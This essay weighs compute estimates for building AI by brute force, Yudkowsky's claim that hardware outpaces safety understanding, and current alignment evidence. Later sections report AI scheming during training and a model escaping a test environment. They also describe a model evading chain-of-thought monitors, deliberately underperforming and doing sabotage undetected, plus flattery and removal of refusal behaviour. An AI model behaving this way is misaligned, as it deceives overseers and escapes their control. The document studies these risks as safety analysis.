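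Evolution cannot have worked this way either. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10^40 creatures would be only enough to try every genome up to 66 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion. Baum concluded that evolution did not search the space of genomes by brute force. Natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, which works only if the steps from simple creatures to intelligent ones are small enough.

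### What the other methods need

To rerun evolution on a computer, a programmer would start with simple simulated nervous systems, copy them with random changes, and keep the ones that did best on some test. The programmer would not need to understand how the surviving systems work, but would need to supply an environment for the simulated creatures and a *fitness function*, a rule that scores them. A bad rule will produce creatures that are good at something other than what the programmer wanted.

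Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain's neurons and connections in great detail and then simulating them on a computer. It would require knowing how neurons work and which of their details matter, and a scanner able to capture those details, but it would not require knowing how the brain thinks. The result would be a copy of a particular person's mind, so Anissimov's worry that a blind search would miss human values does not apply in the same way.

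A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. A training program runs the network on examples, measures its errors and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is much more efficient than random mutation because the program calculates which way to change each number. The builder needs a suitable network structure, a lot of data and a way to score the output, but does not need to know how the trained network works.

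Exhaustive program search is the only method that needs almost no understanding, just a test for success, but it is hopeless. The other methods don't need a theory of thought, but they do require knowledge of a good environment and scoring rule, the biology of neurons, or a training method that works. Yudkowsky's "good hacker" would have to get this knowledge from somewhere. Textbooks and published code now provide it for neural networks, but nobody has it yet for scanned brains.

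### How much computing is a brain?

Moravec started from the retina, which he knew about from years of work on robot vision. He estimated that a computer doing a billion instructions a second could match the retina's detection of edges and movement. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's nerve tissue, so he multiplied to get roughly 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

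In a 1998 paper that Anissimov cites, Bostrom counted signals instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (junctions between neurons) each, 100 signals a second per synapse, and five bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. Anissimov used the same figure for a computer that surpasses a human.

The most thorough estimate came later, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He put most weight on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does, which gave between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and saw an under 10 per cent chance that the task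 needs more than 10^21.

Much of the gap between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from the neuron firing rates they use. Carlsmith found that an average synapse carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, whereas Bostrom assumed 100. Changing only that rate to one signal a second in Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10^15, which is close to Carlsmith's central figure.

Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. He took artificial networks that already do part of what the visual system does and scaled them up to the whole brain, but gave these estimates less weight because nobody knows exactly what that part of the brain is doing. He also used the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't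 do more operations than that. He did not consider this argument conclusive. He also warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low estimates.

These figures are for a computer with ideal software. A scanned brain might need much more computing, because its builders wouldn't know which details they could leave out. Shulman and Bostrom give the operations needed for different models of a neuron, which we can multiply by the brain's 10^11 neurons. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second per neuron, or 10^14 for a brain. A realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, or about 10^17 for a brain, so the pocket computer could just about run one in real time. A model that also divides each neuron into many compartments would raise the total to between 10^20 and 10^21. Knowing more about brains would therefore reduce the computing needed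 by a factor of up to ten million.

A single Nvidia B200 chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second, which exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But storing a hundred trillion synapses at one byte each would fill the memory of about five hundred B200s. By Carlsmith's estimate, five hundred of these chips do as much arithmetic as about a thousand brains. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that somebody might create an AI by accident on a machine of that size. Many companies now own that much hardware, and none has reported this happening.

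### From running a mind to finding one

Running a finished AI takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 operations to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 it used to label a picture.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a much more capable system with the algorithms of 2020. She considered a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could calculate the amount directly, so she used several quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors.

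Her *lifetime anchor* is the amount of computing a human brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The pocket nanocomputer would take 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, to do them, and the building would take a thousandth of a second. If this were the amount of computing needed, Yudkowsky's remark about anyone with a nanocomputer would be roughly right, provided the person also had a learning algorithm as good as a baby's.

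Cotra doubted that anyone had a program that learned as efficiently as a child. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on about ten thousand lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with abilities that evolution produced, such as a feel for faces and for how objects move. She therefore guessed that a system of this kind would need about a thousand times the anchor, or 10^27 operations. She then gave less weight to amounts of computing that companies could already afford, because somebody would probably have trained a transformative AI if those were enough. This raised her median to about 10^28. She gave the whole hypothesis a probability of only 5 per cent.

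Cotra's adjustments for human engineering are fairly arbitrary, as she acknowledged. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment reported in *Open Thread 422*, that she judged algorithms to be a few hundred times worse than the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms improved a great deal over that time. This seems a serious weakness in the adjustment, though it doesn't affect the 10^24 figure.

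Cotra put most of her confidence in estimates based on neural networks. She multiplied three numbers: the operations the network does per second of experience, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether it has done well, and the number of such lessons it needs. The middle number, which she called the *effective horizon length*, was her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. Her median estimates run from 10^31 operations, if a lesson typically takes half a minute, to 10^38, if it takes a year.

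Another anchor, based on the human genome, also assumes lessons that last years. But it assumes the network has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, because evolution had to search only for a compact recipe rather than a whole brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a recipe soon.

Her *evolution anchor* is the computing that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they do 10^25 operations a second. She dated the first animals to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 operations.

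The table shows how long each amount would take on Anissimov's two machines.

| Estimate in Cotra | Operations | Pocket computer, 10^17 a second | Building, 10^27 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 4 months | a thousandth of a second |
| Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 10^28 | 3,000 years | 10 seconds |
| Neural network, half a minute per lesson | 10^31 | 3 million years | 3 hours |
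| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 1 billion years | 5 weeks |
| Neural network, 9 hours per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 10 billion years | 1 year |
| Neural network, a year per lesson | 10^38 | 30 trillion years | 3,000 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 3 × 10^16 years | 3 million years |

The pocket computer is fast enough to be useful only in the first row. The building is much faster, and would finish within about a year in the case Cotra thought most likely (nine hours per lesson). But it is not something "anyone" could own, since Anissimov expected it to need a hundred gigawatts, from a network of nuclear reactors or ten thousand square kilometres of solar panels. Even the building would take three million years to repeat evolution if that required the full estimated amount of computation.

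### The argument from evolution

People believe that a search without understanding could produce a mind mainly because natural selection was such a search, and it produced us. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two conclusions that writers have drawn from this. Some, including Moravec, argue that the problem cannot be very hard if a blind process solved it, so human engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. Moravec compared the problem with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Others argue that we could repeat natural selection itself on a fast enough computer.

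The brute-force argument needs something like the following evolutionary argument, which has three premises. First, evolution produced human intelligence. Second, if it did, producing intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process. Third, computers will soon be able to carry out as much selection as occurred in our evolutionary past. If all three are true, we will be able to evolve a human-level AI.

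Shulman and Bostrom tested the last premise by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, together they have 10^24. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10^25. They calculated that a computer would have to sustain between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. The low end looks like a mistake, because their simplest model of a neuron needs about one operation a second, so simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed would take 10^34. Over a year, that comes to 3 × 10^41 operations, very close to the figure Cotra reached by a different method. With the most detailed model of a neuron, the total is ten billion times larger.

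A programmer would not have to copy evolution's waste. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It often selects against intelligence, because big brains use energy and take years to mature, which is a disadvantage for an animal that will probably be eaten young. Cotra adds that populations grew as large as their habitats allowed, and were probably much larger than an efficient search would use.

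Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating how much a programmer would save by avoiding all this. They wrote that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). If we reduce Cotra's 10^41 by 5 orders, the building needs about thirty years and the pocket computer three hundred billion. With a saving of 10 orders, the building takes under three hours, but the pocket computer still takes three million years. With 25, the pocket computer finds a mind in a tenth of a second. The uncertainty about how far the search can be shortened is therefore much larger than the difference between a nanocomputer and an ordinary chip, so we cannot tell from better hardware alone whether the method works.

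Cotra offers some evidence that designed training could need far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 operations, roughly what nervous systems performed in a hundredth of a second of evolution. If designed training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it could beat nearly all human StarCraft players. StarCraft is a narrow skill, though, and the gain in efficiency may not carry over to general intelligence.

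#### The cost of a world to live in

Both estimates count only the nervous systems. A programmer would also have to simulate a world for the creatures to live in, which evolution already had. For animals as simple as a nematode, this could easily take more computing than the nervous systems. If simulating each worm's body and surroundings took a million operations a second, a hundred times as many as its nervous system, the total would rise from 10^41 to 10^43, and the building would need three hundred million years.

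Shulman and Bostrom reply that the simulated world need not look like nature. AI programs often learn in abstract settings, such as games or formal mathematics, and an environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a physically realistic one. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how simple an environment can be and still produce general intelligence. Robots could use the real world instead of a simulation, but the real world can't be sped up, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years.

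#### What to select for

A programmer who evolves programs by selecting for skill at chess will get programs that play chess. To get a general AI, the programmer needs a test that only general intelligence can pass, which is hard to write without understanding intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom see the choice of test mostly as an advantage, because a human can select for intelligence directly and set tests that gradually get harder, so that progress doesn't stall as it did in nature. But a programmer who can do this well already knows quite a lot about intelligence, and is no longer using brute force in the sense that worried Anissimov.

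Thorough tests also take a lot of computing. If each candidate uses as much computing as a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and we need to watch a year of its life to judge it, each test takes 3 × 10^22 operations. The pocket computer could run a hundred such tests in a year, far too few for a blind search to make progress. The building could run a trillion in the same time.

#### The luck we could not see

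Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on the premise that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. The people on that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common, because planets where it never evolved have no observers. This *observer selection effect* means that our existence alone does not tell us how lucky the Earth was. If it was that lucky, a programmer would have to rerun evolution on roughly 10^1000 simulated planets, and none of the savings above would make any difference.

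Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. Every observer finds that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether success is common or rare, so finding this out tells you nothing about how common it is. The *self-indication assumption* adds that you should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so you should think this 10^1000 times as likely, whatever biologists may discover. That would rescue the argument from evolution, but it is hard to accept that we can learn how easily brains evolve without looking at a single one. Shulman and Bostrom do not rely on this assumption.

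They look instead for evidence that the selection effect cannot explain. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that evolution can produce that much intelligence fairly easily once there is a nervous system. It does not show that a brain like an octopus's could evolve into one like ours.

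The timing of our arrival is also evidence about how many unlikely steps the evolution of intelligence required. If it required n very unlikely steps, one after another, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share that get there as early as ours did is (4.5/5.6)^n. That share is about a fifth for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred, so our history probably did not contain a hundred such steps. However, the calculation doesn't limit how unlikely each step was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits the timing as well as one with odds of one in a thousand.

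These considerations suggest that any extraordinary luck came early, before or during the origin of nervous systems. A programmer who starts with simulated neurons doesn't need to repeat that luck, as long as the simulated neurons have whatever mattered in the real ones. The selection effect therefore weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't refute it, and the amount of computing the search would take remains the larger problem.

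### How large training runs have become

Companies develop AI by training neural networks, and nobody has evolved a general AI from simulated worms. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

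This number is rather uncertain, because Epoch AI had to work from xAI's often vague public statements. Estimates for other companies are no more certain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 and labels the figure speculative. The first model in its data to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about thirty models would have passed it by the start of 2027.

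Larger runs may well have taken place since Grok 4, as companies often keep these figures secret. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 by the middle of 2026, but no published estimate confirms this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will pass 10^27 before June 2027. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless companies buy more chips to compensate.

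By Cotra's estimates, Grok 4's training used about as much computation as five hundred human lifetimes, or fifty seconds of evolution. But her thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020. In his review of her forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, while she had expected them to improve by about 30 per cent. Together with the growth in hardware, this means effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Five years of tripling is a factor of about 240, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure and a hundredth of her lowest estimate for neural networks. The conversion is rough, because algorithms improve much faster on some tasks than on others. (Alexander gives the evolution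 anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own text has 10^41.)

Cotra's main forecast, which gave a median date of 2053 for transformative AI, also moved earlier. In 2023, Tom Davidson revised it to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. A further recalculation with Epoch's measured growth rates gave 2030. Neither revision changed the biological anchors. Her forecast was wrong mostly because the industry was approaching those anchors faster than she had assumed.

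Language models also save computation in a way that Shulman and Bostrom did not list. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, which contains much of the knowledge that evolution and thousands of years of culture produced. A network trained on that text does not need to repeat whatever luck evolution needed to produce creatures who write. This is probably a large part of why fifty seconds' worth of evolution has achieved so much.

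Training Grok 4 on Anissimov's pocket nanocomputer would take about 160 years. Six hundred such machines would finish in three months and use about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, a little more than an American household uses in a year. Epoch's figures imply that the real run used more than 300 million kilowatt-hours. So a hobbyist with several hundred nanocomputers, the training code and the data could repeat at home what now takes a huge data centre. That would be a dramatic change, close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. But the hobbyist would be relying on the data of thousands of researchers and on a method they had already worked out on silicon.

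## Whether more computing power makes AI more dangerous

That hobbyist could copy a published method for building an AI. Making the AI safe would be another matter, and in 2008 Yudkowsky argued that extra hardware does nothing to help with it. His argument, in the twelfth section of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, covers computing power from any source, so it does not depend on nanotechnology. We can call it the *asymmetry claim*. It has three premises:

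1. The more computing power people have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to build an AI.
2. To make an AI safe, they need to understand a great deal.
3. Computing power gives them none of that understanding.

If all three are true, more computing power makes a dangerous AI more likely, because it enables people who cannot make AI safe to build it.

Yudkowsky added a joke to the first premise, which he called Moore's Law of Mad Science. The original Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, the minimum IQ to destroy the world "drops by one point" every eighteen months. If the joke were literally true, the minimum would have fallen by 13 points since he drafted the chapter in 2006. A task that required an IQ of 160 then, which about one person in 30,000 has, would require 147 now, which about one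 in 1,200 has. This fairly small drop would multiply the number of people able to do the task by more than twenty-five.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose people learn to build a powerful AI in one year and learn to make it safe in some later year. The years in between are the dangerous period. Faster computers bring the first date forward, and if the third premise is true, they don't change the second, so the dangerous period gets longer. But if faster computers also speed up safety research, the second date moves forward too. If extra computing power brought the first date forward by five years and the second by eight, the dangerous period would be three years shorter.

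The chapter also explains why Yudkowsky distrusted the techniques of 2006. Users of neural networks could not tell how a network reached its decisions, and he saw no easy way to change that. Evolutionary programming, or breeding programs, produced code that did what its users asked most of the time in the circumstances they had tested, but might also do something else. He thought this was not reliable enough for a safe AI, which would have to keep exactly the same target through repeated self-improvement. In his nightmare scenario, mature, powerful and public techniques combine into an AI, but nobody can make a Friendly one without redoing three decades of work.

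### Building without understanding

The first premise has held up well, although the computing power came from silicon rather than nanotechnology. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in seventy years of AI research. In chess, most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-made edge detectors with neural networks.

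Sutton sees one pattern in all of these. Building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress levels off, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the one built on human knowledge. He concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. He picked his own examples, and some human insight survives even in those, since modern vision networks, as he notes, still use a few general ideas about images. His advice on how to succeed comes very close to Yudkowsky's first premise, but he draws no conclusion about danger from it.

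The people who run the largest projects agree. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI accepted this lesson around 2017 and sought much more computing power than it had planned to use. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make along the way, and says that progress on them tends to go with access to computing. In 2010, the Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. That suspicion looks about half right, because researchers did need new insights, but mostly about how to train networks efficiently and much less about how thinking works.

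The table compares what the writers of the early 2000s predicted with what companies went on to do.

| | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source of computing | Nanocomputers | Silicon chips in data centres |
| Method | Searching through or breeding possible minds | Training neural networks, largely on human writing |
| Builder | Any good hacker, perhaps by accident | Large companies, on purpose |
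| Builder's grasp of the result | Almost none | Partial |

The prediction was least accurate about who would build AI. Moore's Law of Mad Science considers only how clever a builder must be. Builders have come to need less theory of intelligence, but the largest training runs have become much more expensive, which has kept the number of builders small. That number may eventually grow, because a given amount of computing gets cheaper over time, and so does repeating what someone else has already done.

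### "Grown, not crafted"

The second chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that AIs are code running on computers but are very unlike software that people write by hand.

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that engineers write and understand the process by which data shapes a network, but not the network that results. If an AI tries to escape from a test environment, nobody can find and delete the line of code that makes it do so. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop, which according to Soares largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", the company retrained it a little, and it began to call itself Hitler.

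Pachocki uses almost the same phrase, "grown more than designed", so the AI industry and its fiercest critics agree on this but disagree about what follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their view in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* with the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. Many different sets of drives would produce that behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, evolution "trained" early humans to reproduce, and they did, but people did not end up wanting as many children as possible, and few compete to donate to sperm banks.

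If this is right, the second premise of the asymmetry claim is true because testing an AI's behaviour cannot reveal which drives produce it. To predict what the AI will do when it becomes more capable or its circumstances change, a builder would also have to understand the inside of the network.

### Minds made from human writing

Training on human writing differs from the blind search Anissimov imagined, which picked a mind more or less at random. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in AI assistants, and that it would not know how to train one that was not human-like. *The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), offers an explanation. A language model first learns to predict human text, and so learns to simulate many different characters. Later training brings out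 and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The paper cites evidence from models' behaviour, from how training carries over to new situations, and from studies of models' internals.

The asymmetry claim covers only computing power and understanding, and leaves out human writing. A company that has no theory of kindness can still train a model on millions of descriptions of kind people, from which the model can learn things about kindness that neither the chips nor the programmers supplied. But the same writing also describes many liars and tyrants, so the company still has to get the model to take on a good character and stay in it.

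Counting arguments offer a different reason for pessimism. Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, set one out in a report on whether AIs might scheme against their makers. Many goals would lead an AI to pretend to be helpful during training, and only a narrow range would make it sincerely helpful, so training seems more likely to produce a pretender. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion elsewhere. Far more of the networks that fit some training data have memorised it, and will fail on new data, than have learned the underlying pattern. By that reasoning, neural networks should nearly always fail on new data, but they often do well.

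The parody refutes anyone who treats training as a random draw, but it doesn't show what training actually produces. Networks usually do well on new data that resembles their training data, while the pessimists worry about an AI in a situation unlike any in its training, such as having the power to do whatever it likes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument from human writing in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this would not make her drunk, and if it did, she would get worse at predicting. Likewise, a model can predict thousands of people without resembling any of them, and can recite noble sentiments without holding them.

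They are right that predicting many people is different from being one. But the actress had a personality before she walked into the bar, whereas a network begins as random numbers. The two sides disagree about whether training gives it drives of its own, besides the characters it can play, and the analogy assumes that it does. The analogy also concerns what the actress feels, while Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendliness was about behaviour, so an actress who never stepped out of a kind role would satisfy it. The remaining worry is that she might step out of it under pressure.

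In another of the book's online answers, *If AIs are trained on human data…*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such training makes an AI somewhat more likely to care about human ideas, but add that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected. The comparison seems poor because monkeys type at random, whereas training corrects a language model word by word, so a model trained on Shakespeare can produce much of *Hamlet*. Their better point is that a model can learn how people use the word "kindness" without being guided by kindness.

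Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. That criticism is fair for the actress and the monkeys, but Yudkowsky and Soares also collect real cases of strange behaviour in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Conversations between several language models drift into gibberish, and GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models rate as delightful. Soares puts more weight on chatbots that encourage users' psychotic delusions, even though the same chatbots, when asked, answer that such a person needs sleep. These cases show that models differ from people in ways nobody intended, but they are weak evidence that a more capable model would try to do something catastrophic.

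### Training models to behave

Companies also train their models to behave well, and by their own measurements they are getting better at it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at resisting attempts to trick it into misbehaving, and better at staying within the scope of what its users have authorised. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so capability and good behaviour improved together on these tests.

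Soares would not find this reassuring. He says an AI would behave well in training whether it had come to care about the right things or had odd drives that happened to overlap with them. Good behaviour is therefore no evidence either way, so he looks at the failures instead. His argument has some force, but it proves less than he wants. If failures in unusual situations are evidence of odd drives, then a fall in the number of such failures must be some evidence against those drives, or at least against their being harmful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that even if today's models run on a tangle of alien drives, they behave safely in many situations they never met in training, so alien drives may be compatible with a fair amount of safety.

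Pachocki's description of the training methods is less reassuring than his company's figures. In one method, graders (usually other AIs) compare a model's actions with a written set of principles and reward it accordingly. He says this works very well on average but is brittle, because it depends on whether the training covered the right situations. The other method relies on the human writing the model was first trained on, including the decent characters in it, but further training can weaken the character the model learned from that writing. If a company trains a generally well-meaning model hard to achieve very difficult goals, the model can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts until they permit whatever achieves those goals.

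This last problem gives some support to the asymmetry claim. Human writing may protect a model that has mostly learned to predict text, but companies can use ever more computing power to reward success at hard tasks, which counteracts that protection. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, though he gives no details. He considers Astra much better aligned than Sol, but says more capable models will need a good deal more progress, and safety may not improve enough faster than intelligence.

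### Reading a model's reasoning

If behaviour alone is a weak guide, the next best option would be to look at the reasoning behind it. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought* that people or other AIs can read. OpenAI rewards a model for good final results and tries not to reward or punish anything in the chain of thought, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

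Yudkowsky did not expect more powerful AI to give safety researchers a new tool, but this one became possible only once companies could train models that reason in words. Pachocki says more generally that progress on safety has usually been closely tied to progress in AI. His other example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which was also key to making the early assistants useful. Strictly speaking, the third premise is therefore false, because computing power has contributed to safety research by producing models that researchers can study and read. It has also contributed very indirectly. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, relays his observation that better hardware led to the internet, which helped a community of people worried about AI to form.

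Further progress seems to be making chain-of-thought monitoring less effective. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in a more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

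These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide, so they show that it can evade monitors, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, which it takes to mean that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the findings make the good news about behaviour less certain, since a model may receive fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its monitors miss more. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so better behaviour is probably the main reason, but this explanation will be harder to rely on if monitoring keeps getting weaker.

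Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. They have also become much more capable without writing any reasoning down. At least the last two are improvements in capability, so nobody can easily remove them while still making models more capable. He thinks the problems may be solvable.

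Fortune (2026) reports another worry about Astra's design, a "looped" network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

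#### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity, which is called *interpretability*. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that nobody could easily make neural networks less opaque. That still seems about right, but researchers have made some progress. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers have used this understanding of a safety-related behaviour to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but others can use it to remove the refusals.

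Each finding of this kind explains only one piece of behaviour. Pachocki compares the work to neuroscience because researchers discover small mechanisms, but nobody can fully describe what the whole system does. He says results also become harder to interpret as models become more capable. He hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal activity together with its written reasoning, which would be another use of computing for safety.

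### Paying for safety with computing

The most direct test of the third premise is to spend computing power on safety research and see whether the research makes progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and being tricked into helping with something harmful. For each problem, the agents had to find a way to retrain a small language model to misbehave less.

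Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each would propose a method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

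The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem using the geometric mean, in which one zero makes the whole score zero, so an agent could not succeed by excelling at some tests and ignoring another. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

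The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. For every problem, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods they selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also usually did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

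Still, an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus perhaps 75 hours on the training chip. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to about $4,800 for each problem. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents also outperformed people on the problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

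Chen and colleagues then tried a task closer to what a company would need, having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought that version to 65 per cent on their measure of good behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released, although the early version had already had some safety-related training.

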